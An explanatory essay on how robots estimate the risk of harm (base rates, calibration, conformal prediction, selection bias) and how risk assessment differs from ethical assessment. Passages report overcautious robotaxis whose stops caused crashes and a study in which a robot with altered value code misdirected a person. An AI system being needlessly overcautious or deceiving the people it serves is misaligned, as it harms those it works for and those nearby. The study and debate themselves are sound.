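If the soup robot scalds someone on 1 in 10,000 trips and has 100 near misses for every scald, 30,000 trips should include about 300 near misses, enough to measure their rate to within about 11%. But to estimate the scald rate from near misses, the manufacturer needs to know the ratio of 100 to 1, which it can learn only from actual scalds. An update could also change the ratio. For example, a robot with better balance might pass closer to people and still hurt fewer of them. Some accidents also happen without a near miss, such as a fire that starts after the robot has left a blanket on a heater.

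Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more frequent in a simulator and corrects the estimated rate of harm for the increase. Suppose a child runs into the path of a robot carrying hot liquid on 1 in 10,000 real trips, but on every second simulated trip. The simulator has made the cause of scalds 5,000 times as common, so each simulated scald counts as 1/5,000 of a scald. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 100 scalds, the estimated real rate is 100/5,000 scalds per 1,000 trips, or 1 in 50,000 trips. Without the change, the simulator would need about 50,000 trips to produce one scald.

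This method, called importance sampling, works well when one thing can go wrong in one way. In a crowded scene, the simulator has to alter the behaviour of many people at many moments and multiply together the corrections for each change. A few simulated runs can then receive nearly all the weight in the estimate, which makes it unreliable. Liu and Feng report that many existing methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

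Feng and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains the other vehicles in a simulation to challenge the car under test. Liu and Feng explain that the training concentrates on safety-critical moments and discards the rest, which contain no information about how to create danger. They report that this greatly reduces noise. Discarding ordinary moments makes sense here because the network only has to learn how to create danger, whereas a risk predictor also has to recognise safety.

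Accelerated testing depends on knowing how often the dangerous behaviour happens in reality. If children run out twice as often as the manufacturer thinks, the true rate of scalds is also twice the estimate. It also depends on an accurate simulator, and it can't find dangers that the simulator doesn't contain. Staged accidents like those used to train WAtcher are similarly limited to what their designers imagined. They can teach a robot what an accident looks like, but not how often accidents happen.

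### Why most alarms would be false

The rarity of danger also affects how often an alarm is correct. In WAtcher's main test, about 45% of the movements were dangerous, and the detector flagged 92.5% of those and 8.1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 such movements, 4,500 would be dangerous and 5,500 safe. The detector would raise about 4,160 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so about 90% of its alarms would be correct.

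Now suppose that only 1 movement in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 movements, 10 are dangerous, and the detector catches about 9 of them. It also flags 8.1% of the 9,990 safe movements, or about 809, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

If π is the share of actions that are dangerous (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F). The table applies this formula to the same detector at different base rates.

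| Dangerous actions | Alarms that are right | Remaining risk when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 56% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0008% |

The detector's balanced accuracy is about 92% in every row, which makes it a fair way to compare detectors, but it does not measure how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. In simulation, the robot in *WAtcher* chooses a new movement about once a second. If 1 movement in 1,000 were dangerous, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 12 seconds and miss a dangerous movement about every four hours. *WAtcher* also reports that, among movements the policy itself proposed, the detector rejected 82.0% of the dangerous ones and 5.3% of the safe ones. At those rates, and with the same 1 in 1,000 movements dangerous, 1.5% of the alarms would be for dangerous movements.

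An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is usually false. In the 1-in-1,000 case, an alarm raises the estimated risk from 0.1% to 1.1%. The robot dusting around a vase should refuse any movement with a risk above 0.5%, so it should act on the alarm. If it only has to pull back and try another movement, each false alarm delays it by a few seconds. If it has to ask its owner, she will get about 290 needless questions an hour and will soon approve everything without looking. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, nearly 90 times lower.

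Designers can correct a detector's scores for the base rate if the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data. They convert each score into odds, multiply by the odds of danger where the detector is used, and divide by the odds of danger in the training data. In WAtcher's data, 29% of the examples were dangerous. A score of 90% from a well-calibrated detector trained on them would correspond to about 2% in a home where 1 movement in 1,000 is dangerous. This correction requires knowing the base rate in that home. It also assumes that real dangers look like the staged ones and that safe movements in the home look like those in training.

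A different approach is to train in stages. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) finds that existing predictors tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss dangerous events, and proposes increasing the share of dangerous events in the data step by step. In an invented example, a first filter keeps 99% of the dangerous actions and only 1% of the safe ones, which raises the share of dangerous actions from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. About half the alarms from a second detector with WAtcher's rates would then be correct. But the safe actions that the first filter keeps are the ones that look dangerous, so the second detector would probably make more mistakes on them than it did in its own tests.

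### Outcomes missing from the record

A recording shows what happened after the action someone took, but not what would have happened after the alternatives. This can make dangerous actions look safe. Suppose the child is restless 20% of the time, and carrying soup past her has a 5% chance of scalding her when she is restless and a 0.1% chance when she is calm. Her parents take that route only when she is calm, so recordings of them suggest a risk of 0.1%. A robot that can't tell whether she is restless, and always takes the route, has a risk of 1.08%, nearly 11 times as high. More recordings of the parents would make the robot more confident in the 0.1% estimate without correcting it.

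Recordings of skilled people contain few accidents for the same reason. Statisticians can sometimes correct for the choices people made, but only if the recordings include whatever those choices depended on and somebody occasionally took each action in each kind of situation. Carrying hot soup past a restless child to collect the missing examples would be too dangerous, so the manufacturer would have to use a simulator, or a dummy and cold water.

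A robot that rejects risky actions creates similar gaps in its own data. An accident may reveal that it was wrong to approve an action, but a rejected action is never carried out, so the data can't show that it was harmless. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with ContactGuard by letting the robot complete the grasps it had rejected, which is acceptable when the worst result is a dropped box.

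Liu and Feng mention another option, Tesla's "shadow mode", which looks for rare events by comparing what the automated system would have done with what the human driver did. They say the literature gives no details about it. The comparison can find situations where the two disagree, but it doesn't show what the system's choice would have led to.

A robot can also cause harm without detecting it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo taxi that drove onto a freeway near San Francisco because of a routing error and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past safely. More than two minutes after the taxi stopped, an SUV trying to drive around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

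Waymo reported this crash to the federal regulator. But a robot that recorded only contacts with its own body would have logged an uneventful stop, and might have learned that stopping in a traffic lane is safe. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out a kind of harm that cautious robots may be especially likely to cause. In the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, almost all of the taxis' own mistakes were overcautious.

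### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Someone also has to decide which recorded actions to label as dangerous. Suppose a robot moves a knife over a person's hand and misses it by a centimetre. WAtcher's rules classify this movement as safe because they don't count near misses as hazards. Zhu and colleagues count carrying a knife over someone's hand as harm, even without contact. A network trained on both sets of labels would get contradictory labels for the same movement.

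Designers can reasonably label only actual injuries as dangerous, or label near misses as dangerous too. With only injuries labelled, the network's score estimates how often injuries happen, but the information in near misses is lost. Including near misses provides more examples of danger, but the score then estimates how often either event happens, and designers can't convert it to a probability of injury without knowing what fraction of those events are injuries.

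Accident records can also suggest the wrong cause. According to the L.A. Times, Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and its vehicle was standing still in 82 of them. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. A network that learned only from crash labels might learn to avoid stopping at red lights. To prevent this, someone has to work out what each vehicle contributed to the crash. The Insurance Institute's researchers did so by reading and coding the written crash reports. *Rise of the machines*, their paper, calls this method "unsustainable" as the number of reports grows.

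Delayed harm makes actions even harder to label. If a blanket on a heater catches fire after 20 minutes, a robot that acts once a second has taken 1,200 actions since putting it there. A short labelling window misses the fire, but with a longer one, unrelated actions may be labelled as dangerous. Safety critics learned from accidents have the same problem. If a critic discounts future harm by 1% per step, a fire that is certain to happen 1,200 steps later gets a score of about 0.000006.

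Some harm is never recorded. The U.S. road safety regulator estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this when it calculates how often human drivers have injury crashes. Without the correction, its cars' estimated reduction in injury crashes relative to those drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Annotators also make mistakes, and these matter more when danger is rare. The people who checked WAtcher's labels disagreed with 4.3% of a random sample, which is tolerable when 29% of the examples are dangerous. But suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones. The data would contain about ten safe actions labeled dangerous for every action that really is, and a network that reproduced the labels perfectly would mostly raise false alarms.

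Designers can ask several people to judge each case and train the network on the share who call it dangerous. If three out of five do, the label is 0.6. This keeps the disagreement in the data, but the label measures opinion and is weak evidence of how often the action would hurt someone.

### Unfamiliar homes

Risk estimates are calibrated if harm follows about 5% of the actions rated at 5%, and likewise for every other value. Low estimates are hard to check. Among 1,000 actions rated at 0.1%, a manufacturer should expect one accident. The chance of seeing none is 37% if the estimates are right and still 14% if the true risk is twice as high, so a record without accidents is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

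Estimates can also be calibrated on average but wrong in every home. Suppose a robot rates the risk of going through a doorway at 1%. In nine homes out of ten the true risk is 0.1%, and in the tenth, which has glass doors, it is 9.1%. The average risk is 1%, as predicted, but the robot overestimates the risk in most homes and dangerously underestimates it in the one with glass doors.

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, makes this worse. WAtcher's detector lost 16 points of balanced accuracy on tasks it had not seen in training, and its scores might not have dropped to reflect the added uncertainty. A manufacturer could recalibrate the scores in each new home, but it would need examples of accidents from that home.

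Robotaxi results also vary by location. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that in the Insurance Institute's study, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had slightly more, though the sample there was small. Some of this variation may come from differences in how often human drivers crash in each place. In Waymo's own data, its rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

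One remedy is to use the robot only in conditions where its makers have tested it. The L.A. Times reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. Elon Musk's explanation was that the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. A home robot could likewise refuse to carry hot liquids in rooms unlike those in its training data. But it would have to notice that a room is different, and Cao and Bansal's slippery-road test showed that a set of predictors can agree and all be wrong.

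Conformal prediction, which Mootz and colleagues used to set the thresholds of their filters, offers a more formal guarantee. Suppose the designers have 99 examples of dangerous actions that were not used in training. They run the detector on these examples and set the limit at the lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it scores below all the others and escapes detection is 1%. The guarantee holds for any detector, however poor, and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

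The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and a poor detector may need such a low limit that it flags nearly everything. The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate, which can hide a much higher rate for one type of danger, as it did for one of the filters that Mootz and colleagues tested. The rarity of danger also remains a problem, because guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 held-out examples of danger.

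The most important assumption is that new dangers come from the same source as the old ones, but accidents staged in a laboratory are not a random sample of what happens in kitchens. Cao and Bansal's adaptive version relaxes this assumption, but it helps only if errors appear before the danger.

### Choosing the most underestimated risk

Even if a robot's risk estimates are right on average, the estimate for the action it chooses may be much too low. Suppose it considers 100 actions, each with a true risk of 5%, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true risk, which puts it near zero. If the robot chooses the action with the lowest estimate, it will therefore tend to treat a 5% chance of harm as almost no risk.

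Because all the actions are equally risky, the robot's choice is no worse than any other. The error still matters because it defeats the risk limit. With a limit of 1%, each action in this example has a 2.3% chance of being wrongly estimated as below the limit. With 100 actions, the chance that this happens to at least one is 90%. A planner that considers more actions in search of a safe one is therefore more likely to choose one whose risk was underestimated.

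Errors shared by all the actions reduce this effect. If half of the variance is common to all 100 estimates, the lowest estimate averages about 1.5%. But shared errors can also make the robot underestimate the danger of every action at once.

Considering fewer candidates also helps, though slowly. With ten actions, the lowest estimate still averages only 1.9%. Proposing one action at a time does not remove the problem, because a robot that tries again after each rejection is still searching. WAtcher's robot stops after three rejections in a row. If its policy kept proposing dangerous movements, and the detector missed each one independently 7.5% of the time, one would get through within three attempts 21% of the time.

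A second estimate with independent errors is a stronger check. If an action has to pass the 1% limit on both estimates, the chance that at least one of the 100 gets through falls from 90% to about 5%. But two networks trained on the same recordings are unlikely to have independent errors, and both may underestimate the danger of the same action.

Designers can also move each estimate toward the average. Suppose the true risks differ from one another by about 1 percentage point and the estimates err by about 2. Only a fifth of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences, so if the average is 5%, an estimate of 0% should become 4%. To make this correction, designers need to know the average risk and the size of the errors, which they can learn only from data on actual harm.

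Developers can also calibrate the detector on the actions that the planner selects instead of on a random sample. This measures the detector's errors on those actions, but only for the current planner. A new version of the planner that searches more widely may find different errors.

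## How risk assessment differs from ethical assessment

Suppose the soup robot accurately estimates that two routes each carry a 0.1% chance of a scald, and it assigns a scald the same loss of 900 on either route. One route passes the robot's owner, who asked for the soup, and the other passes a visiting child. Any risk measure that ignores who bears the loss, such as the average loss or CVaR, rates the routes equally.

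Most people would still want the robot to pass the owner rather than the child. The owner wants the soup, knows that the robot might spill it and can tell it to wait. The child gains nothing from the trip and is too young to agree to the risk, and nobody has asked her parents.

Risk assessment estimates what harm is likely and how bad it would be. Ethical assessment concerns whether it is permissible to impose that risk, on whom and for what purpose. An ethical assessment needs a risk estimate, since a 0.1% chance of a scald may be acceptable where a 10% chance is not. But the estimate alone doesn't determine whether the risk is permissible. Some people would send the robot past the owner even if that route were twice as risky.

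In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks distinguishes judgments that are morally significant from judgments with moral content. A risk score is morally significant because somebody may get hurt if it is wrong, but its content is an empirical claim about what will happen. The judgment "It would be wrong to carry the soup past her" has moral content. Researchers disagree about whether a robot needs to make judgments of that kind or only needs a good enough risk assessment.

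### A robot that heads off another robot

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol added an ethical rule to the consequence engine, the built-in simulator that the corridor robot used to test its next actions. Winfield explains on Robohub that the engine blocks actions it rates as bad, and that "bad" means unsafe in a safer robot but something different in an ethical robot.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a hypothetical robot and person both heading for a hole in the ground. A simulation engine tests four possible actions and rates the danger of each, to the robot and to the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

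| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the rule, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it must choose the action least dangerous for the person. Here, the robot turns right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

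An ordinary risk assessment that counted danger to both parties would also favour the collision, because the danger scores for turning right add up to 8, compared with 10 or 20 for the other actions. The rule makes a difference when helping is more dangerous for the robot. If turning right meant a danger of 10 for the robot and 4 for the person, the total would be 14, and a robot that minimised the total would let her fall, while a robot following the rule would sacrifice itself. The rule is ethical because it counts danger to the person, whereas the corridor robot's engine counted only danger to the robot, and because it puts her first.

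The team tested the rule with small wheeled robots and a hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot A, which had the engine, was given the hole's location. Robot H stood in for the person and could not detect the hole. When A was alone, it always steered around the hole. When H drove toward the hole, A left its own path, came close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, and continued to its goal once H had turned away. A succeeded in every run.

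The researchers then sent two stand-ins toward the hole at the same time. In the 33 runs reported in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), A saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, A had enough time to save one, but it started toward one stand-in, noticed the other and changed course. The engine made a new decision every half second, and nothing committed A to its previous choice.

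Winfield's team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But A's worst failures did not come from lacking an answer to a hard moral question. The two stand-ins were alike and equally close to the hole, so almost every moral view would accept picking one at random rather than losing both. An instruction to finish one rescue before starting another would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. The choice would be a real dilemma if one of the two were a child, or were in less danger but easier to reach.

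The rule is also flawed when only one person is involved, because any difference in that person's danger, however small, outweighs any danger to the robot. The robot would destroy itself to spare someone a slightly harder bump. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which presents a formally verified model of the engine, acknowledges the same limitation. Its language for ethical rules cannot express an exception that lets a robot move too close to a person to prevent its own destruction. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the engines on the real robots avoided strict priorities by combining the danger to people, the danger to the robot and the robot's distance from its goal in a weighted sum. A weighted sum can express such exceptions, but with the wrong weights, it would let the robot neglect a person to save time.

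In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield writes that the robot cannot choose its rules or justify its decisions, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". He still thinks it reasons about ethics in a limited sense, because it compares consequences under an ethical rule. The robot makes no moral judgments by the definition Sparks uses, because it cannot consider whether following its rule would be right.

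### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argues that building ethical judgment into machines is a mistake. People disagree about ethics, so no ethical code could satisfy everyone. A machine that matched human moral behaviour would sometimes behave immorally, as people do. He wants machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" and never make a non-trivial moral judgment about a person. The chapter's subtitle calls machine ethics "a wrong approach", although he proposes only that safety engineering should supplement the philosophical discussion.

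In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yampolskiy compares safety engineering to designing a product, where the main question is whether the system follows its specification. His example is a military drone that finds possible targets but leaves the decision to fire to a person. He worries that people who hand moral decisions to machines could not take that power back or punish a machine for a wrong decision. He accepts that safety engineering works only for machines that are not fully autonomous, but he thinks fully autonomous machines can never be safe and nobody should build them.

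For the soup robot, his approach might produce a rule that it must stay at least two metres from any child while carrying hot liquid. The robot would then take the route past the owner without any moral reasoning, and because the limit is fixed, an inspector could check that the robot obeyed it.

But whoever writes the rule has to judge that children deserve more protection than adults and decide how much inconvenience that protection is worth. People disagree about these judgments too, so the objection to ethical codes also applies to safety specifications. Safety engineering changes who makes the judgment and when, which may be a good enough reason to prefer it.

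*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a similar case using a seat belt, which protects people without any sense of ethics. The paper suggests that machine learning models could likewise help people make decisions while engineers add safety mechanisms directly. The comparison works well for a speed limit or a lidded bowl but less well for choosing a route, because a seat belt never has to protect one passenger at the expense of another.

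### Safe but wrong, and right but unsafe

A robot can avoid all physical danger and still behave badly. Suppose the soup robot keeps the child out of the kitchen by telling her that a monster lives there. The lie is cruel, but a risk assessment limited to burns would rate it as an excellent precaution because it reduces the chance of a scald to nearly zero.

An action can also fail a risk assessment and still seem right. Suppose the owner is having an asthma attack and her inhaler is in the next room. The quickest way to fetch it takes the robot past the child at a speed above its safety limit. Many people would think it right for the robot to go anyway.

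When risk assessment and ethical assessment conflict, there is a good argument for putting safety first if the possible harm is severe and irreversible. People can usually correct an overcautious decision later, but they can't undo a death. The robot's moral reasoning may also be wrong, either because its makers chose poor principles or because it applied good ones badly. This argument is strongest when doing nothing is harmless. In the asthma case, waiting could be fatal too, so caution doesn't clearly favour either choice.

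A robot could follow moral rules within a hard limit on risk, but someone has to choose the limit, and the limit gives the robot no guidance in an emergency when every available action exceeds it.

Calling a robot "safe" already involves some ethics, because it means that the robot causes no undue harm, rather than no harm at all, and deciding what is undue requires a moral judgment. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, give the example of a surgical robot, which has to treat the incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as unacceptable, although both are cuts in a patient's body.

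### What makes a risk acceptable

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, lists factors that help determine whether a risk from robots is acceptable. Two of them, the severity and probability of the harm, belong to ordinary risk assessment. The others are whether the people at risk have consented, whether they understood what they were consenting to, who they are, and who decides what is acceptable.

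Their example for consent is tobacco smoke. Passive smoking is more objectionable than smoking, even if it is less dangerous, because passive smokers did not choose the risk. The owner of the soup robot is like the smoker, and the child is like someone sitting nearby. The owner's consent may be less informed than it seems, since she probably knows that the robot can spill things but not how often it scalds people.

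Lin and colleagues conclude that consent does not decide whether armies may deploy robots. The laws of war don't entitle enemy soldiers or civilians to know which weapons they face, and require only that armies try to limit harm to civilians. That reasoning doesn't apply to a kitchen, where the owner could ask the child's parents or wait until the child has left. Lin and colleagues also argue that civilians are entitled to more protection than soldiers because only soldiers have accepted a dangerous role. This argument applies more easily to the kitchen, since a child visiting a house has not accepted the risks of living with a robot.

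Lin and colleagues consider three standards for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. Each person could decide for themselves, or the decision could depend on what a fair and informed person would think, or on evidence and expert testimony. They reject the first standard because civilians have no say in the risks they bear and because people's feelings about risk vary too much. They consider only the third plausible for military robots.

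Evidence can show how often a robot scalds people, but experts have no special authority over how many scalds a household should tolerate for convenience. The third standard therefore works better for the empirical half of the question than for the ethical half. Lin and colleagues themselves describe acceptable risk as partly a social construction and suggest surveying what Americans have accepted.

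They also identify a "first-generation problem": if a risk has to be proven before anyone can call it unacceptable, somebody may have to be harmed first. They propose testing the robots extensively away from people, then in increasingly difficult trials, and deploying them once they make no more mistakes on average than a typical human soldier. Such testing can find common faults, but measuring rare ones would take a very long time, as the arithmetic on harmless trips shows.

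Comparing averages also leaves out who gets hurt. Suppose people carrying soup scald 90 adults and 10 children in a million trips, while robots scald 50 of each. The robots pass the test because the total is the same, but they scald five times as many children. A fair standard would compare the risk to each group as well as the average.

Hutler and colleagues argue that people may hand a task to an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe that it will respect the duties they would have if they did the task themselves. If it would be wrong for a robot's owner to carry hot soup over a child's head, she can't avoid blame by sending the robot to do it. They make an exception where little harm is possible, such as when a robot vacuum cleaner might bump into someone's toe.

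### Sharing risk on the road

Self-driving cars distribute risk among road users whenever they choose where to drive within a lane. Moving away from a cyclist brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the passenger's. An engineer can add risk-sharing principles to the cost function, the formula that a planner uses to compare possible paths.

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways. The invented numbers in the table combine the likelihood and severity of injury to each person.

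| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Near the middle of the road | 5 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Partly in the oncoming lane | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

A car that minimised total risk would pass close to the cyclist, as would one that protected only its passenger. A car that minimised the risk to whichever person was in more danger would drive near the middle of the road. A car that aimed only to equalise their risks would drive partly in the oncoming lane, which is worse for both people than driving near the middle. Equality is therefore a poor goal by itself, though it can be useful alongside others.

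A planner can combine the three principles in one formula:

J = (p + c) + w₁ max(p, c) + w₂ |p − c|

Here p is the passenger's risk, c is the cyclist's risk, and the planner picks the path with the lowest J. The weight w₁ sets how much extra the risk to the person in the most danger counts, and w₂ sets how much inequality between the two risks counts. With both weights at 0.1, J is 10.5 for the path close to the cyclist and 11.7 for the middle path, so the car drives close to the cyclist. With both at 1, the values are 24 and 18, so the car takes the middle path, as it does whenever both weights are equal and above 0.25.

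All the ethical disagreement in this example is about the weights. Two companies could have the same forward model and the same estimates of each person's risk, but their cars would still treat cyclists differently if the companies chose different weights. Someone might also add a term for responsibility, so that a cyclist who ran a red light counted for less, or a term for benefit, since the passenger gains from the trip and the cyclist doesn't. Publishing the formula would let people argue about these choices, which they can't easily do when a neural network has learned them from recordings of human drivers.

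As with the soup routes, a modest error in the estimates could reverse the ranking of two paths. Assessing each person's risk separately also requires two accurate estimates instead of one.

### Harmful compared with what?

To count harm, a robot needs a baseline, meaning a situation to compare the outcome with. Suppose a toddler reaches for a pan of hot soup on the stove. If the robot does nothing, she pulls the pan over and burns herself in 100 out of 1,000 such cases. The robot has two ways to help:

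- It can call an adult, who arrives in time to prevent 50 of the 100 burns. The other 50 happen as they would have anyway.
- It can snatch the pan away. This prevents all 100 burns, but the robot splashes 50 children who would have been fine.

Calling an adult and snatching the pan both leave 50 children burned, so if the burns are equally bad, the risk is the same. Compared with doing nothing, though, calling an adult prevents 50 burns and causes none, while snatching the pan prevents 100 and causes 50. If the robot gives a burn it causes twice the weight of one it prevents, calling scores 50 and snatching scores 100 − 2 × 50 = 0. If it weights them equally, both score 50 and it has no reason to prefer either.

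A record of how many children were burned would not be enough to distinguish the two methods. The robot would have to know what would have happened to each child without its help, and ordinary recordings don't contain that information.

Doing nothing is also only one possible baseline. If the baseline is the moment before the toddler reached for the pan, when she was unhurt, both methods leave 50 children worse off and doing nothing leaves 100. If the baseline is a careful babysitter who would have prevented 90 of the burns, both methods fall short by 40. If a manufacturer penalised the robot only for making things worse than doing nothing would, the robot could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 also uses doing nothing as its baseline.

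The choice of baseline reflects the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids both: a robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The medical principle of "do no harm" mainly forbids causing harm, and Hutler and colleagues treat helping as a separate duty that can conflict with it. Winfield's rule is closer to Asimov's law, since it requires the robot to collide with a person to save her from a fall. A strict ban on causing harm would require the robot to stand still while she fell, even though the danger scores would be identical. A defender of the collision could compare it to a surgeon's incision, a small injury that prevents a worse one.

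Failing to act can count as causing harm. Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient causes the resulting infection, because removing the sponge was part of its task. By the same reasoning, a cooking robot that left a pan's handle sticking out would have caused a toddler's resulting burn, not merely allowed it. Designers therefore have to define what a robot is responsible for. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing accidents upstairs, but may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it detects one.

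### Can people settle the values in advance?

Even when a robot assesses only risk, the calculation depends on value judgments. Someone chooses which harms count, how bad each one is, which baseline to use, how heavily to weigh rare disasters, and what level of risk is acceptable. With no change in the kitchen, raising the loss assigned to a scald from 900 to 1,100 would reverse the average-loss ranking of the soup robot's original routes past the child and over the rug.

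A more careful version of the claim is that people can make these choices beforehand and leave the robot an empirical question, such as how likely it is to scald the child. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* takes this approach by assuming that someone outside the system has already decided the ethical priorities. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a later version of the system that uses Asimov's laws as a test ethical code to rank simulated actions, while acknowledging the laws' "obvious shortcomings". Another code could replace them without changing the simulator.

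Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) show in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a robot's values can be separated from its predictions. In their game, one humanoid robot stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons. A second humanoid robot had information on which button was correct, and it predicted the outcome of five actions: going to either button, pointing at either one, or doing nothing. When the "person" headed for the wrong button, the second robot waved its arms toward the correct one.

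The researchers then changed only the line of code that calculated how desirable each outcome was, so the robot still predicted outcomes in the same way. With one version of that line, it rushed to the correct button itself and blocked the other player. With another, it pointed the player to the wrong button.

Vanderelst and Winfield take this as a warning that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could corrupt a robot's ethical rules, and they doubt that it is wise to build such rules into safety-critical machines like driverless cars. They think explicit rules make a robot especially vulnerable because they concentrate its behaviour in a few lines of code. But the same objection applies to robots that only assess risk. Reversing a sign in the code could make a consequence engine choose the most dangerous action instead of avoiding it. The experiment is therefore a better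 argument for securing any robot that can predict harm than for choosing safety over ethics.

Fixing values in advance works best when the task is narrow. Sparks gives the example of chess, where a good move is one that makes winning more likely. He argues that no such definition of "good" exists for a machine with general abilities, because pursuing any fixed objective can lead to terrible results in some situation. Having the machine learn what people want only partly solves this, since people sometimes want terrible things. His conclusion is about artificial general intelligence. A robot that only carries soup is much closer to the chess program, and a household robot that accepts any spoken request is somewhere in between.

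Even once the values are settled, the robot needs to know more than how likely each injury is. If the rule is that competent adults may accept risks for themselves but children may not, the robot has to recognise who is a competent adult. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may leave a competent adult free to take risks. If consent matters, the robot also has to know whether the guest agreed to let it pass with the soup. These are empirical questions, but a risk assessment limited to injuries would leave them out. When the robot can't answer them, it can hand the decision to a person.

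A single risk score also loses information that the robot needs to apply the ethical rules. The two soup routes score the same, even though one carries a 0.1% chance of scalding the owner and the other a 0.1% chance of scalding a visiting child. A robot that divides the work this way should therefore keep a separate estimate for each person and each kind of harm, and combine them only when it applies the rules that people have chosen. WAtcher couldn't support this because it produces a single score.

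Hutler and colleagues argue that the trade-offs a robot may make are ultimately political, like those in public health policy, and that democratic institutions should settle them after studying what the people affected need and value. That seems right for self-driving cars, which endanger strangers. In a home, a robot's owners might reasonably set some limits themselves, such as how much risk to a vase they will accept, but not how much risk to impose on their guests.

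### Ethical risks on the designer's worksheet

Designers can also assess ethical risks before they build the robot, using the guidance in BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016. The standard defines ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", as quoted in Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020). An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, based on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

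This method uses the procedure of a conventional risk assessment but applies it to harms that collision checks and injury scales leave out. It requires no moral reasoning from the robot, because a team of people identifies the hazards and decides what to do about them.

Winfield demonstrates the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear connects to the internet, recognises its owner's face through cameras in its eyes, holds conversations and tells stories. Parents can also use it to watch and listen to their child remotely. The assessment covers several kinds of risk, including psychological, privacy and environmental risks. For each hazard, the team records the risk, rates it high, medium or low, and lists ways to reduce it. Winfield reports that the exercise led the team to reject some functions as too risky and to suggest new ones, such as having the bear announce that it needs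 to sleep.

For the soup robot, such an assessment might reveal a conflict that a scald estimate would miss. Keeping a camera on the child at all times would make her movements easier to predict, but it would also record somebody else's child throughout the visit. The designers could have the robot process the images without storing them. An assessment could also reveal that constant warnings about danger might frighten the child.

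The definition in BS 8611 is about well-being, so it doesn't directly address whether a risk is fair or whether anyone agreed to it. A team could complete the worksheet and still miss the difference between the two soup routes, unless someone thought to ask who would be sitting beside them. Winfield acknowledges that the process is subjective and may not expose every ethical risk, because it depends on the team's ability to imagine what could go wrong.
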